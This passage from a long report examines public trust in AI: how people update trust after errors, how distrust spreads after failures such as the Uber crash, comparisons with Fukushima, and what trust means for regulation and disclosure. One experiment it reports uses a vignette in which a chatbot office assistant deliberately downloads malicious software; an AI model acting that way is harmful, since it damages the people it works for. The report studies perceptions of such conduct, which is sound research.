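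In the beta model, a user can count only the failures she notices. Someone who never checks a legal case that a chatbot invented may keep trusting it, while someone who sees it miscount the letters in a word may stop. Trust based on visible errors will therefore be too high for systems whose mistakes are hard to detect, and may be too low for systems whose mistakes are obvious but minor. This is a limit of the experience account, because people can respond to performance exactly as the model describes and still trust a system too much or too little.

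In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) finds neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them. In one experiment he reviews, participants underused both human and AI agents that outperformed them at the task. They seem to have been reluctant to give up control, which would look like distrust of AI in any study that offered only an AI system.

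### Repairing trust after an error

In the beta model, trust recovers through further successes. Explanations, corrections and apologies could speed recovery only by changing what people believe about the failure.

Correction has the clearest support. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people tend to avoid algorithms because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm could learn made them more willing to take its advice. The basic beta model doesn't account for learning, because it treats a system's ability as constant and gives old failures the same weight as recent ones. If the new user in the example halves the weight of a failure because she believes the developer has fixed the fault, her trust falls from 0.60 to 0.40 instead of 0.30, and she needs 3.75 successes to recover instead of 7.5.

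Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This control may restore people's use of a system more than their trust in it, because relying on a forecast is less risky when they can correct it.

Explanations of how a system reaches its answers have a weaker record. In an experiment on classifying film reviews, described by Irlenbusch, highlighting the words a system had relied on or showing how confident it was could reduce trust when its reasoning looked odd to people. In another experiment, explaining how a hiring algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make managers more willing to accept it. Feedback on how the algorithm and the human had each performed worked better. This fits the beta model, because feedback, unlike an explanation, adds outcomes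 to the count. Lower trust may also be appropriate if an explanation reveals that a system relies on the wrong clues.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received one of these remedies was more willing to use the algorithm than about 59% of those who did not. Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, or about 71% on the same measure. Their suggestions for further tests include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

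Most of these remedies aim to increase the use of an algorithm, which helps only if the algorithm is reliable. Telling people that thousands of others like a system would presumably raise trust even in a bad one. A good test would therefore use two systems, one reliable and one not, and check whether a remedy raises trust only in the reliable one.

An apology doesn't improve a system's record or show how often it will fail. It could still make a failure matter less if people take it as a sign that the company admits its faults, which is a judgement of integrity more than of ability. Researchers could separate the effect of an apology from that of a correction by showing participants the same error followed by an apology, a correction, both or neither, and then letting them keep using the system. If they also measured trust in strangers beforehand, they could see whether trusting people accept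 an apology more readily, and whether the difference lasts after the system fails again.

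## How far trust falls after a public failure

People learn of most large failures from the news, often without ever having used the system that failed. Suppose a woman reads that a state's software wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Her trust in that software may fall a little or a lot, and it may recover in weeks or stay low for years. She may also begin to doubt other software, such as the program that checks her own tax return, or lose confidence in the agency that bought the faulty system. These effects can vary independently, so she could forget about the software within a month and still distrust the agency ten years later.

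The spread of distrust to other AI systems is easier to study than how far trust falls or how long it stays low, because researchers can show people a news story about a failure and then ask what they expect of other systems. Measuring the other two requires surveys from before and after the failure. Surveys from both times exist mostly by luck, or because an organisation asks the same question every year.

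### From one algorithm to the next

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 Americans on failures in public services. In a typical study, half the participants read that an algorithm had made wrong decisions and the other half that a person had. One story retold the real case of a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state's algorithm cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, working for a different state would make wrong decisions too:

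| Service and participants | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 people | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks, 202 people with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, 502 people | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, no further information | 5.28 | 4.39 |
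| Unemployment benefits, after reading that the algorithms differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

(The last two rows come from one study of 403 people.) Participants expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second official, but the gap was moderate, about a third of a standard deviation in the sample matched to the US population. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about an algorithm would expect more errors about 60% of the time.

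Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as all alike, much as they see members of a group they don't belong to. Participants rated the algorithms doing such work as more similar to one another than the people doing it (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. The last row of the table is stronger evidence. When participants read that different states hire different contractors and that the algorithms have little in common, the gap shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, which is small enough to be chance. The message came close to telling participants what to answer, but it should have made little difference if they had simply disliked algorithms or expected perfection from them.

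Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge had no effect on the gap. It was as large among people with a technology background as among people without one, and larger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology.

A fair objection is that the two stories differ in scale. A state has one algorithm for a task but many officials, so one official's failure is weak evidence about the others. A further study by Longoni and colleagues partly answers this objection by varying whether an algorithm, a person or a brand was at fault. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21), even though a brand is a whole organisation.

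After reading about a failure, people expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second official. The studies don't show how much the failure changed either expectation, because none included a group that rated algorithms without first reading about one. They also can't show that participants were wrong to expect more errors from the second algorithm. If Kentucky had bought its software from the same firm as Arkansas, a failure in Arkansas would be a good reason to worry in Kentucky. Longoni and colleagues think such overlap is unlikely for government systems, which agencies commission separately. It is more likely for today's chatbots, many of which run on the same few models.

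### Later experiments

Other researchers have mostly confirmed that distrust spreads from one algorithm to others, but they haven't always found that it spreads further than it does from one person to others. Four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* again found that people generalise more from an AI system's errors than from comparable human errors. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, which Reich and colleagues also found to be a reason people avoid algorithms. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found in *One Bad Apple* that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones, according to a summary by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

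Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested the effect of deliberate wrongdoing. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who had downloaded malicious software on purpose or had done nothing wrong. The harmless version served as a control, which the benefit studies lack. Reading about the malicious download raised ratings of how likely chatbot assistants in general were to act immorally by 1.19 points on a seven-point scale. The increase for human assistants in general was 0.82 points, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

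In a second study, Manoli and colleagues gave the assistant a name and asked about "AIs" and "humans" in general. The sabotage damaged people's view of AIs but not of humans, which they call a double standard. I would expect this even from fair-minded participants, because everyone knows a great many humans, so one saboteur adds almost nothing to what they know. Most people know far fewer AI systems. Comparing the two kinds of assistant is fairer, and the evidence for a difference there is weak.

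Distrust can also spread from one task to another within a single system. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images, and set its accuracy separately for each task. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Roughly a third of a change in opinion may therefore carry over to the next task, and only about a tenth to the one after that. Some of this link may arise because people who give high estimates for one task probably do so for every task.

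The kind of error may also affect how far distrust spreads. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. When an AI system failed at something humans find easy, they inferred too much from the failure about its other abilities. A chatbot that adds up a restaurant bill wrongly could therefore lose more trust than software that misses a tumour most radiologists would also have missed, even though the missed tumour is far worse.

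### The company, the agency and the expert

In three of their studies, Longoni and colleagues asked participants whether they would apply for a public service if they needed it. Some had read about a failed algorithm and were asked about a service where an algorithm handled claims, while others had read about a failed official and were asked about one where an official did. The first group was less inclined to apply, by 0.5 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. In a similar study of child protection, participants rated their trust in a police department in another state. Trust was 2.52 when the department used an algorithm and 4.02 when it used a person.

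People's expectation that the second algorithm would also fail accounted for only 0.36 of the 1.5-point gap in trust in the police and 25% to 30% of the reluctance to apply. The rest probably reflects unease about letting software decide such matters, which people may well have felt before reading about any failure. The police department had no part in the original failure, so the study doesn't show what happens to trust in the agency responsible.

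Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm had caused harm than when a person had. Together with their own results, this would mean that distrust spreads more to other algorithms than to the company behind the brand.

People may lose trust in a human expert who fails while using AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants judged a technician who succeeded or failed at a task. Among the 219 participants whose technician had AI support, failure lowered trust in the technician on all three measures. Trust in the AI did not fall detectably, though a study of this size would often miss effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

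### Self-driving cars after two accidents

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA) had already been asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and those earlier surveys provide a baseline. *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (AAA, 2018) gives the 2018 figure below, and *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) gives the two for 2017. The later figures come from AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

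| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Accident since the previous survey shown |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

Fear rose by ten points within about four months of the December survey. With around 1,000 drivers in each survey, as in 2025, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four points, so the rise is real. A year after the accident, fear was still eight points above its December level. By 2022 it was lower than before the accident. These surveys are the clearest available measure of how far trust in an AI system falls after a failure and how long the fall lasts, although AAA blamed several "high-profile" incidents for the change, not only Uber's.

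AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, not Uber's in particular. The ten points therefore measure how far distrust had spread to the whole technology. Trust in Uber's own cars may have fallen much further.

AAA's surveys found no similar rise in fear of self-driving cars after the accident at Cruise, a robotaxi company. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permit. The share of people who were afraid was two points lower in the next survey than in the last one before the accident. A brief rise could have come and gone between the surveys. Fear was also already high, so fewer people could become afraid.

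The largest rise in the table, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, came before the Cruise accident. It roughly coincided with the jump in Americans' concern about AI after ChatGPT appeared, so general fear of AI may have spread to cars. Carlist also mentions investigations into fatal accidents and the debate about Tesla's driver-assistance system. Fear of self-driving cars can change by ten points or more without any single famous accident. The 2018 rise is easier to attribute to the accidents because it reversed a fall and came so soon after them.

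Fewer drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles in 2023 than in 2018, but trust had also fallen. In spring 2018, just after the accident, 20% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, compared with 9% in 2023. About a quarter were unsure in 2023, up from 7% in 2018, which may partly reflect how AAA offered that answer. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that the share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13% in 2025. Broderick (2026) reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans appeared to be warming to the technology by October 2026.

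The effect of failures in automated government is harder to measure in this way because the failures have no clear date. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that scored applications for risk. The affair came to light over several years before the government resigned in January 2021, during a pandemic that was also changing trust in government. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income data to demand repayments that welfare recipients often did not owe, also ran for years before the government gave it up. A "before" survey would have to predate the first complaints, and a later fall in trust would include the effects of everything else that had happened since. Robodebt also relied on simple averaging, so people may have seen it as a failure of government rather than of AI.

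### Nuclear power after Fukushima

The best-documented loss of confidence in a technology concerns nuclear power. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before and directly after the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, added a third survey that October and analysed the 463 people who had answered all three. The accident made them less accepting of nuclear power. The same people answered each time, so the fall can't be due to a change in who took part, as it might be in the AAA surveys. But people who return three postal questionnaires about nuclear power are probably more interested in it than others in Switzerland.

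UKERC's *Survey into public perceptions of nuclear energy* summarises surveys from Britain and Japan between 2005 and 2011. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese trust in nuclear safety and regulation fell significantly, while British attitudes to nuclear power hardly changed. The Japanese were less supportive of nuclear power than the British even before the accident, and about a third of British respondents remained favourable after it.

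Wouter Poortinga and his colleagues were surprised that British support for nuclear power, which he calls "reluctant acceptance" in PoliticsHome's *Where was the Fukushima effect*, survived the accident, because Chernobyl had led to long-term opposition in the 1980s. Poortinga suggests that Britons blamed an earthquake and a tsunami, which they did not expect at home, although an official report had called the accident man-made. Longoni and colleagues' participants, after reading that algorithms had little in common, were less inclined to judge other algorithms by one that had failed. If Poortinga is right, Britons were similarly reluctant to judge their own reactors by Fukushima.

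Evidence on how long trust stays low is less complete. Siegrist and Visschers' last survey came only half a year after the Fukushima accident. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2018), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, followed Swiss opinion from 2012 to 2014, so they have no baseline from before the accident. They note that news coverage of nuclear power's benefits recovered to about its earlier level, while attention to its drawbacks stayed high. Near one Chinese nuclear power station, trust and acceptance had partly recovered after three years.

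### Does earlier trust soften the fall?

As Kristiansen and colleagues describe the Swiss results, trust strongly affected how people saw the risks and benefits of nuclear power both before and after the accident, and through these perceptions their acceptance of it. This could be true even if acceptance fell equally among trusting and distrustful people. Suppose that on a seven-point scale a trusting person's acceptance fell from 6 to 5 and a distrustful person's from 3 to 2. Trust would predict acceptance equally well before and after, although both people lost one point. Trust softened the fall only if acceptance dropped less among people who had been more trusting beforehand.

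Britain had more support than Japan before the accident and lost less of it, which fits the idea that prior support helps. But Japan may have lost more simply because the accident happened there. The AAA figures for Millennials, the generation that had been quickest to embrace the technology, suggest the opposite. Their fear rose from 49% to 64% after the Uber accident, the largest increase of any generation. If Millennials made up about a quarter of the sample, though, chance alone could explain why their fear rose 15 points while fear among all respondents rose ten.

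The Swiss researchers measured trust related to nuclear power stations, which is closer to institutional trust than to trust in strangers. Longoni and colleagues asked about trust in a police department only after participants had read about a failure, and they did not ask about trust in strangers. So it remains unknown whether people who generally trust others forgive a public AI failure more easily.

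### Reactors, robotaxis and chatbots

Public failures should lower trust less for AI that people use daily than for nuclear power. A person can't learn from her own experience whether a reactor is safe. Her electricity works the same before and after an accident, so she relies almost entirely on news. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has her own record of good and bad answers, and in the beta model a scandal elsewhere adds at most a few failures to that record. None of the before-and-after surveys described here tests this prediction.

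Self-driving cars resemble nuclear reactors in that few people have direct experience with them. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs robotaxis, had recently used a driverless ride service. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The British stayed calm after Fukushima, so a public can react little to one technology's failure and still be nervous about another technology.

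The parallel is also weaker because nuclear power is a collective choice. A citizen who loses faith in it can vote or protest but usually can't disconnect her home from the reactor. A chatbot user can switch to a competitor, so a company could lose many customers after a scandal with little effect on surveys of trust in AI. When governments use AI to decide benefits, citizens usually have no alternative, so AI in government may be more like nuclear power than chatbots are.

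### Harm that people have already met

Many people accept AI despite having seen it go wrong. In their 47-country survey, Gillespie and colleagues report that 43% had personally experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI. That figure matches the average across 13 kinds of harm, so it understates how many people had encountered at least one. The most common harms were loss of human contact (55%), inaccurate results (54%) and misinformation (52%), and the least common was bias or unfair treatment (31%). At least 55% of respondents must therefore have encountered some harm. Since 72% accept the use of AI at least moderately, at least 27% must have both encountered a harm and accepted AI.

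Most of these harms are much milder than a fatal crash or a false accusation of fraud, and "observed" may include things people saw in the news. Acceptance is also a weak sign of trust, and fewer than half were willing to rely on AI. The survey didn't measure what the same people thought before they encountered the harm, so it can't show how much trust they lost because of it.

Benefits probably explain much of the tolerance, since 73% of people, by the same kind of average, had experienced or observed them. People in emerging economies trust AI much more than people in advanced ones, although they reported slightly more harm (46% against 40%). They also reported far more benefits. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, however, the share who thought the benefits of AI outweigh the risks fell from 50% in 2022 to 41% in 2024.

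Nobody yet knows how many failures, or how serious a failure, public trust in AI would withstand. The AAA surveys show a fall in confidence that mostly lasted a year, followed by an accident with no visible effect, and two cases are too few to explain why the effects differed. Nuclear power is little help in finding a threshold, because the British public reacted strongly to one reactor accident abroad and hardly at all to the next. But one widely reported failure need not destroy trust in a technology for good. Within four years of the Uber accident, fear of riding in a self-driving car had fallen below its earlier level.

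## What public trust and distrust mean for democratic oversight

Democratic oversight of AI means that citizens can find out what AI systems do, and can correct or stop them, through elected representatives, regulators, courts and the press. Scholars disagree about whether this works better when the public trusts AI or is wary of it. American drivers' fear of self-driving cars jumped after the Uber accident but had faded within four years. A regulator who waits for public alarm before acting may find that it comes late, fades quickly or never comes.

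### The case for trust and the case for distrust

The argument for trust is that people cannot check every system that handles their taxes, X-rays and job applications. Trust lets them use these services without inspecting them, and a public service that people avoid does little good. The argument also rests on consent, since a government that imposes software on people who distrust it is governing them against their will. Gillespie and colleagues similarly call public trust central to lasting acceptance of AI.

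The argument for distrust comes from the history of democracy. The political theorist Mark Warren, who edited *Democracy and Trust* (1999), pointed out that liberal democracy grew out of distrust of traditional authorities. Elections, independent courts and a free press let people check their rulers instead of taking them at their word. On this view a wary public is useful, because people who trust a system completely have no reason to ask for an audit of it. But distrust can go too far, since a voter who thinks all companies and officials are equally dishonest has no reason to support the better ones. The political scientist Pippa Norris therefore argues in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) for scepticism, by which she means trust that depends on evidence, and warns against both cynicism and credulity.

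The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that asking for more trust is a mistake, because people should trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who are not. The level of trust in a survey therefore doesn't show whether that trust is well placed. If 46% of people are willing to trust AI, that may be too many or too few. Calibrated trust, which applies the same idea to machines, is the most defensible aim of the three, but it requires voters to know how reliable systems are, which they mostly can't observe.

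### AI spreads without trust

If trust were a condition for adoption, the fall in trust after 2022 should have slowed the spread of AI. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the opposite happened:

| Average of 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Employees whose organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |
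| Say that AI needs regulation | 71% | 71% |
| Would trust AI more if organisations gave assurances | 72% | 80% |

Distrust keeps few people from using AI at work. Across all 47 countries, 27% of employees never use it intentionally. Of these, 12% gave distrust as a reason (about 3% of all employees), while 58% said that AI was not helpful or necessary for their work.

Adoption may not depend on public trust, because employers and agencies decide whether to introduce AI. The people affected often can't refuse, which makes the question of consent more pressing. Their distrust will not stop a system unless a law, a court or a vote gives it some effect.

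### Does distrust create a demand for rules?

Economists have studied a similar question about business regulation. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) compared answers to the standard survey question on whether "most people can be trusted" with the number of steps needed to open a business legally, in up to 57 countries. Countries where people trusted each other less required more steps, and differences in distrust explained about a third of the variation in the number of steps.

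Their explanation is a model in which families raise children to be civic or not. Uncivic people who start businesses harm everyone else, for example by polluting. Where people expect many such businesses, they vote for strict permits. The officials who issue the permits come from the same population, so many of them take bribes. People still prefer corrupt officials to unchecked polluters, so they keep voting for regulation. Heavy regulation and corruption make it less worthwhile to be civic, so the next generation has good reason to distrust others too. A society can settle into this state or into one with high trust and few rules.

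Aghion and colleagues then checked whether distrustful people want more government. Among about 73,000 people in the World Values Survey, those who distrusted strangers placed themselves 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for government responsibility than people in the same country of similar age, income and education. The difference was 0.20 points for distrust of companies, and the researchers detected none for distrust of civil servants. Both differences are small. In the former communist countries, people who distrusted their government were about three percentage points more likely to think that a planned economy can be preferable to a market. The researchers do not claim to have proved that distrust causes demand for more government, and the link between distrust and regulation disappeared among poor countries.

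Public attitudes to AI fit the oddest part of this theory, that people want regulation from governments they doubt. In the 47-country survey, 69% wanted the government or existing regulators to regulate AI, although 40% had low confidence in their government to develop and use it in the public interest. International law was the most popular option, at 76%. An independent AI regulator was the least popular, at 64%, compared with 65% for industry playing a part in regulating itself.

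American polls are similar. According to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, a 2024 Pew survey found that 58% of Americans thought the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, while 21% thought it had gone too far. Yet a January 2026 Fox News poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, found that voters overwhelmingly believe AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly.

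It is less clear that distrust produces the demand for AI rules. If distrust of strangers did, people in poorer countries, who tend to trust strangers less, should want more regulation. But 38% of people in emerging economies thought there was already too much regulation of AI, compared with 20% in advanced economies. This may not refute Aghion and colleagues, since the link they found between distrust and regulation fails in poor countries, but it doesn't support them either. The survey didn't ask about trust in strangers, so it can't show whether distrustful individuals within a country want more rules for AI.

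Distrust of AI itself is a better predictor of support for regulation. People in emerging economies trust AI more and are more likely to consider its regulation excessive. The same pattern appears between social groups. High earners are about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI, and 54% of them said that AI needs regulation, compared with 72% to 75% of people with middle and low incomes. Young people also trust AI more, and 61% of the youngest group wanted regulation, compared with 79% of those aged 55 and over.

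High earners have other reasons to want fewer rules. More of them reported benefits from AI (80%, compared with 60% of low earners), and many may dislike regulation of any kind. The comparison by income also seems to pool all 47 countries. If more respondents in India or Nigeria described their income as high, part of the gap between income groups would be a gap between countries. Researchers would need to compare high and low earners within each country to rule this out.

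Changes over time are harder to explain if distrust of AI is the main reason people want regulation. Trust in AI fell between 2022 and 2024, but the share of people who wanted regulation did not change. With roughly 1,000 people surveyed in each of 17 countries, a rise of two or three points would have been detectable.

Many people who trust AI also want it regulated. In the full survey, 46% were willing to trust AI and 70% said it needs regulation, so at least 16% held both views, which is more than a third of those who trust it. Similarly, people who happily fly or take medicine still want someone to inspect aircraft and test drugs. The demand for regulation therefore seems to come partly from a settled view that powerful technologies need rules. It may last longer than a demand based on fear, which would weaken as people got used to AI.

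### Reliability that voters can't see

Suppose that one state's software wrongly refuses 1 benefit claim in 1,000 and another's wrongly refuses 1 in 100. A person who makes three claims in her life has a 0.3% chance of a wrongful refusal in the first state and a 3% chance in the second. In both states, at least 97% of claimants never experience an error, and some of the rest won't know that the refusal was wrong. Claimants therefore can't tell from experience that the second system makes ten times as many errors. An auditor who examined 1,000 random decisions from each state would expect to find one error in the first and ten in the second, and could usually tell the two systems apart.

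Citizens can therefore calibrate their trust in such systems only indirectly, by trusting the right auditors, regulators and journalists. Warren and the political scientist Michael MacKenzie have suggested that small panels of randomly chosen citizens who study a question could guide other people's trust in the same way. People must still judge whether the auditor or the panel is trustworthy, but a few auditors are easier to judge than thousands of systems, and an auditor who approves a system that later fails leaves a public record.

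People say that they would welcome such help. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance measures were in place:

- the right to opt out of having one's data used (86%)
- monitoring of accuracy and reliability (84%)
- training for employees in responsible use (84%)
- human power to correct or override the system (84%)
- laws, regulations or policies on responsible use (84%)
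- adherence to international AI standards (83%)
- clear accountability when something goes wrong (82%)
- assurance by an independent third party (74%)

Seven of the eight figures lie within four points of one another, so respondents probably agreed with anything that sounded reassuring and did not weigh one measure against another. They were also predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly. Only independent assurance scored clearly lower, although it is the measure most like the audit in the example. Perhaps people doubt that third parties are independent, or don't know what such a check involves.

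Real laws might not have the effect that people expect. Most respondents knew of no AI rules in their country. The European Union's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, a few months before the survey, but in most of the EU's advanced economies fewer than 17% of respondents knew of any rules. A law that few people have heard of may make systems safer, but it can't do much to reassure the public. Trust would probably rise if companies advertised their assurance measures, but it could rise just as much for a bad system with a good label. A label helps people match their trust to a system's reliability only if unreliable systems don't get it.

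Many users rely on AI more than their own checks justify. Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Some of the same people must have told the researchers that they were unwilling to trust AI, so a survey of trust may make the public look more cautious than it is in practice.

### Handing decisions to AI

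People who have given up on officials may prefer that software decide, as the substitution hypothesis suggests, rather than ask for better officials. This would be a serious problem for oversight, because voters can't dismiss a model's supplier as they can a government, and an official who passes on the software's decision can deny responsibility for it.

The largest study of such willingness is *Who lets AI take over* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in July and August 2023. On average, 76% agreed that they would use an AI companion to support them in day-to-day tasks, and 61% that they would talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot. Half would let an AI teacher teach their child. An average of 45% would let an AI doctor diagnose them, with country figures ranging from 26% to 71%.

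These figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and they overstate how much authority people would give up. A companion that helps with daily tasks is closer to a tool than to an authority, and a person can ignore a chatbot's advice. The questions about the doctor and the teacher are closer to delegation, and they drew the least support. None of the four questions was about a judge, a tax inspector or another public official.

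Trust in online information was the strongest predictor. Among otherwise average people, those who trusted it much more than most had a predicted 55% chance of accepting the AI doctor, compared with 30% for those who trusted it much less. However, the researchers describe the scale inconsistently. They label 1 "completely distrust" and 5 "completely trust", but also write that higher scores mean less trust. If higher scores did mean less trust, the finding would be reversed, and people who distrust online information would be the most willing to accept the AI doctor. The labels are more plausible, because someone who doubts online information has little reason to want a diagnosis from AI.

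Yankouskaya and colleagues did not measure trust in institutions, so their study can't show whether distrust of human institutions leads people to delegate to AI. The ranking of countries gives some evidence that it doesn't. China, India and Saudi Arabia were among the most willing to delegate, and in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, between 65% and 90% of people in each of these countries have confidence in their government's use of AI. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom were among the least willing. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people in parts of Asia, the Middle East and Africa see AI as part of a modernisation led by a state they trust, and that a shortage of doctors and teachers makes AI more attractive. Both explanations are guesses, and respondents in some of these countries may be reluctant to criticise their government.

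*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 21% of Americans surveyed had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The poll did not ask whether these respondents distrusted other sources.

### Why honest users lose trust

Oversight depends on knowing where AI is in use. In the 47-country survey, 86% said that news and social media companies should make sure people can detect AI-generated content. But Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The experiments covered tasks from writing messages to analysis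 and art, and the people disclosing included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate, or less proper. Trust fell however the disclosure was phrased, and even when people already knew that the person used AI. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

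Writing for the University of Arizona, the two researchers add that people lose even more trust when others expose their use of AI than when they admit it themselves. Whether disclosure pays therefore depends on the risk of discovery. If d is the trust lost by disclosing, e the trust lost through exposure and q the chance of exposure, hiding is the better choice for a self-interested person when

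q × e < d

If being found out reduces trust twice as much as disclosing AI use, people lose less trust on average by hiding it whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. Many people seem to have made this calculation, at least roughly. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, over half of employees and two thirds of students avoided revealing their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

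The trust people lose by disclosing that they used AI weakens rules that require disclosure, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers some uses of AI. If hardly anyone checks, mainly honest people comply and lose trust, while people who hide their use keep it. Inspections would make hiding riskier by raising the chance of being caught, and fines would do so by raising the penalty. If everyone obeyed a general disclosure rule, the loss of trust would be spread evenly, though the experiments suggest it would still occur.

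Readers who trust an author less for using AI are being unfair if the report is as accurate as one written without it, but their suspicion is reasonable if the author didn't check the AI's output. Readers can't tell which is the case from a label that says only that AI was used, and Lucau and colleagues cite focus groups in which people asked for fuller disclosure of substantial uses of AI.

The loss of trust when AI use is disclosed also varies in size. Lucau and colleagues describe similar losses for news but mixed results for advertising, all from American, Dutch and British samples. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of AI in news writing, found that only some kinds of disclosure reduced trust, and describes a trade-off between readers' trust and their wish for transparency. Nobody yet knows whether the loss of trust will fade as AI use becomes normal.

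### From opinion to law in the United States

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a chance to see how public wariness of AI becomes policy. In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults in the AP-NORC poll said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. The view had lasted since at least February, when the figure was 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

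Yet most accounts of the election give AI a small role. GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) attributes the Democrats' large victory to living costs, the war in Iran and President Trump's deportation policies. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim is an experienced observer, but no exit poll figures support this opinion. Former White House press secretary Sean Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, argued that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028. He was trying to persuade fellow Republicans, though, and the party may not have lost many votes over the issue.

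The AP-NORC poll suggests why such a widespread worry moved so few votes. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. A voter who wants slower development can't vote for it if she sees no difference between the candidates. About 80% wanted the government to make human control a priority and 39% trusted neither party on AI, so at least about 19% of adults must have held both views. They want the government to act but trust neither party to do it, much like the citizens Aghion and colleagues describe.

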